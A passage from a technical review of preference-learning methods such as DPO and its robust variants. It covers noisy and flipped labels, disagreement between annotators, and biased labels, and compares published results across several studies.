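A link as extreme as Kallus's would be easy to detect with the right data. Suppose three responses have rewards spaced 1 apart. At a shift of 1.5, people prefer the best to the middle one 56% of the time, and the middle one to the worst equally often. From these rates, the logistic model predicts that they prefer the best to the worst 62% of the time, but under this link they do so 94% of the time. About 100 labels on each of the three pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

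Chatbot Arena votes can't settle the question because they compare chatbots across many prompts. Averaging over prompts mixes narrow and wide gaps, which could smooth out a sharp bend in the link. Most other preference datasets lack the repeated labels needed for the test.

People may also respond to something other than the reward the model assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues on choices between short stretches of behaviour in sequential tasks. *Regret*, which measures how far each stretch fell short of the best possible behaviour, described those choices better than total reward did. In that case, estimating the link function more flexibly wouldn't correct the mistake, because even the correct link would be applied to the wrong quantity.

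## Whether robust methods win when the noise level is not known

Nearly every robust method has outperformed its competitors in the experiments published with it. In most of these experiments, researchers flip a known share of the labels and have another model judge the responses. Developers don't know what share of their labels is wrong, so a method is useful to them only if it works without that number or with a rough estimate.

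### Symmetric losses under random flips

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, using the digit as the reward. They trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs with 20% of the labels flipped. The network picked the larger digit in 74% of test pairs when trained with the logistic loss, and in 86% when trained with the sigmoid loss.

The advantage is smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 pairs, once with human labels from HH-RLHF and once with GPT-4's labels from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers to 1,024 prompts were more helpful than reference answers. The table gives mean win rates and standard deviations over ten seeds.

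| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 ± 1.4 | 79.6 ± 1.1 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 55.5 ± 1.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 60.2 ± 1.5 | 54.4 ± 1.1 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 60.4 ± 1.4 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| ROPO's loss, no filtering | 86.3 ± 0.8 | 81.2 ± 1.4 | 62.9 ± 1.9 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
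| Ramp loss | 85.5 ± 1.1 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 61.2 ± 1.3 | 59.5 ± 1.3 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 63.3 ± 1.0 | 60.7 ± 1.3 |

Robust DPO used the true flip rate and still did no better than DPO. A coding error could explain this, because the formula for robust DPO in the paper's appendix has a minus sign where there should be a plus, which makes it a multiple of conservative DPO. But the minus sign may only be a misprint. The formula for conservative DPO on the same page is also wrong, and the experiments can't have used it, since it would train the model to prefer the worse response when no labels are flipped.

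With no added flips, the sigmoid loss already led DPO by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 3.0 on UltraFeedback, more than half of its lead at 40% flips (2.5 and 5.2 points). Either the original labels contain enough errors for noise tolerance to help, or the sigmoid loss helps for some other reason, such as moving the policy further from the reference policy at the same $\beta$.

The spread across the ten seeds also understates the uncertainty, because the seeds vary only how a trained model samples its answers. Results vary more between training runs. When Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds, its win rate against a fixed DPO model had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points, depending on the benchmark. A lead of 2.5 points in a single comparison could therefore be luck. But the sigmoid loss was ahead of DPO in all eight combinations of dataset and flip rate, which would be unlikely by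 luck alone.

Hölder-DPO also beat DPO when Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset. Its win rates were 63.1% and 64.7% for models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, compared with 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO. Robust DPO was again slightly worse than DPO. Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss at $\gamma = 2$, the setting they used, so two research groups have found that a symmetric loss beats DPO by about 5 points at this flip rate.

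### Correcting individual labels

Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO, using Cho and colleagues' published code and training recipe. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the labels came from UltraFeedback, and each result is an average over three training runs. The baseline is DPO trained for two passes without added flips, so a score of 50% means a method did as well as DPO on the original labels.

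| Method, two passes | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO, true rate given | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, true rate given | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO scored higher than RW-DPO at 0, 10 and 20% flips but trailed it at 30%. The two never differed by more than 1.1 points, while the standard deviations between runs reached 2.9. Both led DPO by about 20 points at 30% flips, a gap far too large to be chance. In this test, unlike the previous one, robust DPO recovered part of what DPO lost.

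Both winning methods depend heavily on the length of training. After one pass, flipping 30% of the labels lowered RW-DPO's win rate from 48.8% to 31.6% and PLC-DPO's from 48.5% to 32.6%. DPO lost less, falling from 37.8% to 26.4%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the policy needing enough training before it can correct labels. But even without flipped labels, one pass of either method nearly matched two passes of DPO, so both methods may just move the policy faster. Ruling this out would take a comparison at a fixed KL budget, like the one Kallus used, because giving every method the same $\beta$ and number of updates isn't enough.

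The main comparison by Cho and colleagues covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO, compared with 49.2% for RE-PO and 46.7% for ROPO. A method labelled "rDPO" came second, at 55.5%. For this method, Cho and colleagues cite a technique for controlling response length, not the robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues. It did best on HH-Golden, where GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses, with 78.9% to PLC-DPO's 74.3%. If the citation is right, a large gain over DPO on these benchmarks doesn't require any protection against wrong labels.

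### Simulations with known rewards

Luo and colleagues also simulated comparisons in which the reward is a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features, so that they could measure errors exactly. They tried three kinds of flips:

- random flips of 10 to 40% of labels;
- the same rates, with flips more common when an irrelevant feature is high;
- flips of 5 or 10% of labels, only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5.

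The table shows the angle in degrees between the estimated and true weights. Scaling every weight equally changes neither this angle nor the ranking, so the angle reflects only errors in the ranking. The figures for feature-dependent flips are for skewed features.

| Method | Random | Feature-dependent | Clear-cut pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.6 |
| Robust DPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.4 |
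| Likelihood with one flip rate | 21.4 | 32.7 | 5.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 21.6 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| RW-DPO | 21.7 | 32.4 | 5.3 |
| DPO on the correct labels | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 |

Under random flips, no method improved the ranking by much. RW-DPO reduced the overall error in the weights from 63% of their true size to 38%, but nearly all of that reduction came from restoring their scale, which a developer can also do by tuning $\beta$. At 10% flips, RW-DPO's overall error was 22.7%, slightly higher than the 21.2% from the likelihood with one flip rate, which Unbiased DPO uses.

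Correcting for noise helps when the flipped labels are on obvious pairs. These flips do a lot of damage to DPO and are easy to recognize, and RW-DPO removed most of the extra error. Feature-dependent flips, which are probably closer to the mistakes people make, were much harder to correct. At a flip rate of 40%, every method was about 58 degrees off.

### DPO-PRO's text and its tables

DPO-PRO trains against the worst-case label probabilities within a radius $\rho$. Kim and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, using a reward model to supply the preference probabilities. Their table contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO beats the baselines on the reward model's scores at every noise level, including no noise.

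| Method | No noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |

Without noise, the claim holds for the two smaller radii but not the largest, and at 30% noise it fails for all three. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO scores below both DPO and Dr. DPO without noise and at 30% noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it generally does worse on this measure when noise is low.

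DPO-PRO wins at 60% noise, but at that level most preferences are reversed. A 90% preference for the better response becomes 42%, and a unanimous one becomes 40%. With $\rho = 0.1$, DPO-PRO's best margin is zero whenever the stated preference lies between about 35% and 65%, which covers every pair in this condition. The ideal DPO-PRO policy is therefore the reference policy, and the method wins because it does not learn from the misleading labels.

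In a second task, a language model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme that decides which mothers to call. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. At 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. Noise shouldn't improve a method by 29 points, so these figures probably vary a lot from run to run, but no measure of spread is given.

### Human labels as they are

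Tests without artificially flipped labels are closer to what a developer faces. Those with human labels all use HH-RLHF, an old dataset for this field.

Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this dataset. PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same labels, ROPO won 53.1% and RE-PO won 46.7%. But every method eventually made the model worse than it was before preference training, and only PLC-DPO's best checkpoint scored above the starting model on prompts from the dataset. Stopping early would have helped a developer with these labels a good deal, whichever loss they used.

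In Nishimori and colleagues' results without flips, ROPO's loss led with 86.3%, followed by the sigmoid loss with 85.8% and DPO with 84.5%.

Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO as a filter instead. They removed the labels it flagged, roughly 25% of HH-RLHF, and retrained with several methods. All the methods improved, and DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. Developers could therefore filter once and keep their usual training code. The result doesn't show that the removed labels were wrong, however, since dropping pairs in which both responses answer a harmful request might help even if the labels were correct.

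### What each method needs in advance

The table lists what a developer has to supply for each method and the method's score, with DPO's score from the same test in brackets. Only scores marked with the same letter are comparable, because the tests differ in data, models, baselines and judges.

- A: Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback with 40% flips.
- B: Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback with 30% flips, two passes.
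- C: Fujisawa and colleagues, OASST1 with 40% flips, 12-billion-parameter model.
- D: Kim and colleagues, UltraFeedback with 30% noise, reward model as judge.
- E: Cho and colleagues, HH-RLHF without added flips.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Win rate (DPO's) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Flip rate; had the true one | A: 54.4 (55.5); B: 29.9 (34.5) |
| Robust DPO | Flip rate; had the true one in A and B | A: 55.2 (55.5); B: 40.0 (34.5); C: 59.9 (60.2) |
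| Sigmoid loss | Nothing extra | A: 60.7 (55.5) |
| ROPO | Mix of losses, share of labels to drop | A, loss only: 58.4 (55.5); E: 53.1 (50) |
| Hölder-DPO | $\gamma$, left at 2 | C: 64.7 (60.2) |
| Dr. DPO | Radius | C: 62.0 (60.2); D: 29.1 (28.2) |
| DPO-PRO | Radius, preference probability for each pair | D: 27.0 to 27.8 (28.2) |
| RE-PO | Annotator identities, to tell annotators apart | E: 46.7 (50) |
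| PLC-DPO | Six settings, left at a preset | B: 54.0 (34.5); E: 56.5 (50) |
| RW-DPO | Cut-off, saturation weight | B: 55.1 (34.5) |

Knowing the flip rate helped surprisingly little. In both tests that compared them, the two methods given the true rate did worse than the methods that didn't need it.

### Tuning without clean labels

In their simulations, Luo and colleagues tuned every method's settings on correct labels, which a developer doesn't have. Under random flips, fixing RW-DPO's cut-off in advance raised its average error in the weights from 38% to between 48% and 52%, depending on the cut-off. That is still better than DPO's 63% but worse than the 41% for robust DPO with a tuned flip rate. At 10% flips, RW-DPO with a fixed cut-off of 0.85 had an error of 41%, worse than DPO's 36%.

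The choice of cut-off mattered less in the language-model test. Luo and colleagues chose it from three candidates using one of the test conditions, and all three gave win rates within 0.1 points of each other. PLC-DPO isn't very sensitive to its settings either. Cho and colleagues varied its six settings one at a time, and all 24 variants beat DPO, with win rates from 53% to 64%.

A developer who needs to tune a method can use accuracy on held-out noisy labels if the flip rate is constant, but the most accurate method may not produce the best responses. In Luo and colleagues' test with 30% flips, conservative DPO had the highest accuracy on clean labels (66.9%) but the lowest win rate (29.9%), while RW-DPO had an accuracy of 61.2% and the highest win rate. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the method with the lowest win rate, even with perfect held-out labels. The alternative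 is to judge the responses themselves, using people or a reward model, though the reward model may have learned from similarly noisy labels.

### The cost when labels are good

In simulations without flipped labels, the error in the weights is 16% for DPO, 18% for RW-DPO, 25% for PLC-DPO and 45% for robust DPO. Robust DPO's figure is partly an artefact, because the method is identical to DPO when the assumed flip rate is zero, and the tuning evidently included only positive rates. A developer who corrected for flips when there were none would see the same increase in error.

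With language models, robust methods vary more in how much they reduce performance on relatively clean labels. The sigmoid loss didn't reduce it in Nishimori and colleagues' test. PLC-DPO tied with DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, two datasets that Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean, and beat it by about 20 points on both when they flipped 30% of the labels. ROPO did almost as well as PLC-DPO with those flips, but on the original Nectar labels its win rate against DPO was only 26%. ROPO's filter may be discarding useful labels. Nishimori and colleagues tested a version without the filter, but they used other data, so their result isn't a direct test of this explanation.

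### Judges and labels that already disagree

No person judged the responses in any of these comparisons, and the results can change with the choice of judge. Cho and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 77% to 61% on the 80 Vicuna prompts, and from 61% to 57% on AlpacaEval 2, where Claude judged only 200 of the 805 prompts. Its lead over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 2.4 points to 0.3. Kim and colleagues' main measure is more circular, because the same reward model supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

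The Skywork reward model, which Cho and colleagues usually use as the judge, disagreed with 23% of the original UltraFeedback labels. Luo and colleagues used the same judge and also trained on UltraFeedback. If the disagreement is similar in their data, randomly flipping 30% of the labels raises it to about 39%, so their test covers 23% to 39% disagreement rather than 0% to 30%. This might be why both PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO even without added flips. They may be discounting labels that are wrong, or labels that differ from the reward model's preferences but that a person might agree with.

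## Whether disagreement between people counts as noise

Nearly all of these methods assume that annotators share one true reward, so any disagreement between them must come from a random shock or a flipped label. But one person may want a short answer and another a long one, in which case neither label is an error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagreed in two datasets. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and judged that matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt contributed to the disagreement in over 75% of them. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.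 The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the annotators, so a difference in length, for example, may not have decided the choice.

### A majority that cares less

Suppose 60% of annotators value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. The average reward is 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, 60% of labels favour A.

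| Method | Preferred response and margin, unlimited labels |
|---|---|
| DPO | A by 0.41 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 20% flips | A by 0.69 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 40% flips | A, without limit |
| Sigmoid loss | A, without limit |
| Average of the true rewards | B by 1.4 |

DPO already gets the order wrong, and treating the minority's labels as flipped makes the error worse. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot leave out information that poorer users badly need.

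Random errors would help in the 60/40 example. With a noise scale of 1, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority still picks B more than 99% of the time, so 56% of labels favour B. Most labels begin to favour B at a noise scale of about 0.62. Strength of feeling affects binary labels only by making people more consistent, so perfectly consistent annotators reveal nothing about how strongly they feel.

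With more than two responses, the logistic loss ranks each by its average chance of beating a random alternative, as an earlier section showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is the *Borda count*, a voting rule. When people differ, this ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks them first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative.

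The Borda count also depends on which responses appear in the data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys and found that varying how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking of the answers for 306 of the questions.

### What anonymous labels leave open

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with one anonymous label per pair, no *M-estimator* can consistently estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, so a developer can't use one to reliably measure this variation and correct for it. An M-estimator is any method that minimizes a sum of losses over the data, which covers most practical training methods, including DPO. The estimate fails because the loss on a label can't depend on who gave it, so over many labels the average loss depends on the population only through the share of people who choose each response.

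Very different populations can produce the same split of labels. Two-thirds of labels favour a response if everyone prefers it by a reward gap of 0.69. The share is the same if half the people prefer it by 3.37 and the other half prefer the alternative by 0.55, although the average gap is then 1.41.

A population with shared rewards and a label flip rate of $\varepsilon$ produces the same labels as one with no recording errors in which a share $\varepsilon$ of people have exactly opposite rewards. Confusing the two is harmless in this case. If the shared reward gap is $\Delta$, the average gap in the second population is $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, which keeps the order and shrinks every gap by the same factor. That factor doesn't affect a policy optimized under a KL budget. But treating disagreement as flipped labels is harmful when the two sides differ in how much they care or in what they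 care about.

A developer also can't skip the variance and learn the average reward directly. Shirali and colleagues argue this by taking any group of annotators, multiplying their rewards by 100, and adding 99 indifferent people for each of them. The average rewards don't change, but at least 99% of the labels become coin tosses. A larger multiplier, with correspondingly more indifferent people, brings the labels arbitrarily close to an even split, so no number of labels fixed in advance guarantees a ranking better than chance.

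Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) write in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50-50 split may mean that everyone chooses at random, that half the people firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forced a choice. The first case calls for removing noise, the second for personalization, and the third for letting annotators abstain or asking them for more information.

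### What it costs to know more about annotators

Asking the same person the same question twice separates the first two cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting differences between people can be measured by taking the rate at which two people disagree and subtracting the rate at which one person contradicts an earlier answer. In the 60/40 example without random errors, two people disagree 48% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves. If instead every annotator picked A 60% of the time at random, both rates would be 48%. The calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so people who remember their earlier choice will seem more consistent than they are.

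Even then, repeated judgements would show that 40% of people firmly prefer B, but not how much they care. The formal guarantee also requires about 15,000 repeated judgements of a single pair to determine, with 95% confidence, which side of a threshold it lies on when it is 0.1 away. The simulations used at most 64 per pair.

Shirali and colleagues need less. It is enough to know that the same person gave two labels, even on different prompts. From many such pairs of labels, a model can learn how people's choices go together, and this gives an estimate $V$ of the variance in reward gaps between people. They then replace DPO's predicted probability with

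$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. This works best when people differ only moderately. In the 60/40 example with a noise scale of 1, the average gap alone predicts that 20% of labels favour A. The corrected formula predicts 61%, and the true figure is 44%.

An exact method exists if every type of user labels every pair. When all types agree, the odds that they agree on response 1 rather than response 2 are

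$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big),$$

so DPO on the unanimous pairs alone, with the margin multiplied by the number of types, recovers the average reward. But this discards most of the data when people differ. With two types, one preferring A by 1 and the other preferring B by 3, only 29% of pairs get a unanimous label. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best one must throw away every pair with a disagreement.

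They tested this on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's ranking matched the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To get the labels, they resampled each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison does not count the discarded judgements.

Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results uses all the labels but requires more training and storage. Averaging also requires a common scale, because someone who picks B 99% of the time may strongly prefer B or may just choose carefully. Shirali and colleagues assume the same scale for everyone.

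Response times are much easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models each annotator as accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. Larger reward gaps lead to faster decisions. In the 60/40 example with a noise scale of 1, the minority would take less than half as long as the majority on average. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by a suitable function of its response time gives the population's average reward gap, even if people are anonymous and each answers only once. They can also estimate the threshold from the data if everyone has the same one.

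That again assumes a common unit, since a cautious annotator with a high threshold would look indifferent. Their tests used simulations and choices between sooner and later payments, where there is little to read. Reading two long responses takes time that has nothing to do with preference, and standard alignment datasets don't record how long annotators take.

### Experts and crowdworkers

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons covering six models. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used these labels to test whether the choice of annotators matters. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons, so Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and chose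 opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 similar comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

Chance alone could produce reversals at this rate. If all four annotators had the same preferences and each picked the better response 82% of the time, with no ties, 9.2% of the comparisons in such an analysis would show opposite winners. Two such annotators would agree 70% of the time, which is typical of preference data. Randomly reassigning the four annotators to the two pools would show how much of the difference is real.

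Both pools ranked the six models in the same order on both datasets, but Jha warns against relying much on this agreement. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 points, and resampling the MultiPref comparisons changed the position of at least one model 28% of the time. Jha estimates that the probability of such a change would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range, and 99.97% with twenty.

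Training also averages over many labels, so random reversals do limited harm, but a lasting difference in taste between the pools would end up in the policy.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Some labels may reflect neither an error nor a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as answers with no preference behind them and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

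Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, since annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Because the less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, filtering them out changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Whether such filtering would improve a trained model is unknown.

Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret the instructions differently. One may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Asking them the same questions repeatedly would make this look like a lasting difference between people, but clearer instructions might remove it.

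### Mistakes that people share

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not errors that most annotators share. In a psychology experiment, most people judged that Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three-quarters of annotators make this mistake, collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

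The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each label its own rationality coefficient,

$$b = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $D$ is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and $k$ and $\theta$ are settings. When three labels out of four are biased, the correct answer wins only if the biased labels have less than a third of the coefficient of the others. Lowering the coefficient never reverses a label, so the method can't help if every annotator makes the same mistake.

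The researchers tested it on questions about 29 cognitive biases, with three biased labels for each correct one. The trained model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.7% when every label had the same coefficient and 42.4% before training. The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognized each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the 21 biases it recognized most reliably, and by at most one point for the four on which it was close to chance.

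The biased labels were simulated, and each question had a known right answer. When people disagree about a poem, a judge could wrongly treat an unusual taste as a bias. The researchers note the risk of paternalism.

### The case for a single reward

One reply to the objection is that a model serving everyone must compromise. Shirali and colleagues accept this and ask which compromises preference labels can support. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of their labels, so it shouldn't change the ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards have this property. That excludes rules such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. They take the equal-weight average as the natural choice but say choosing the weights is a social and policy question.

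The average may not always be better than a vote. In the 60/40 example, the average lets the minority win because they feel more strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A vote limits those people's influence, but under the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences.

The other reply is that some labels are plainly mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreements that developers should fix, which come from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from those they should keep, which come from people's beliefs and experiences. A preference for the wrong answer to a sum belongs in the first group. But anonymous labels don't show which group a disagreement belongs to.

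### Which views survive

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard loss still ranks responses by average reward even when people disagree, provided that each person's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Under the same condition, Kallus's methods could also recover the relative sizes of the gaps in average reward, because an unknown link function can account for this kind of disagreement. Both results fail when people disagree about a trait such as length, because opinions then vary more on some pairs of responses than on others.

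Label correction handles disagreement between people worst. RE-PO, which estimates how reliable each annotator is, would give a low reliability to someone who disagrees with the majority on most pairs. If that estimate fell below one half, RE-PO could count the person's vote for B as a vote for A. The sigmoid loss doesn't reverse anyone's labels, but it turns a 60% majority into certainty. A developer can defend this loss as majority rule, though not as a way to recover what people want on average. Methods that maximize the probability of beating the reference policy are easier to defend, because they are designed to win a vote and don't need a shared reward.

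Richer feedback can help most where annotators disagree. Fang and colleagues designed their two quality thresholds partly for such disagreement, and the standard deviation they estimate can describe a spread of opinion as well as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show one use for such a spread. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a standard reward model trained on both preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A model that learned a range of rewards for each response, and scored it by the low end of that range, preferred the harmful response for 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. Recovering the average reward would also require "good" or "much better" to mean the same thing to everyone.
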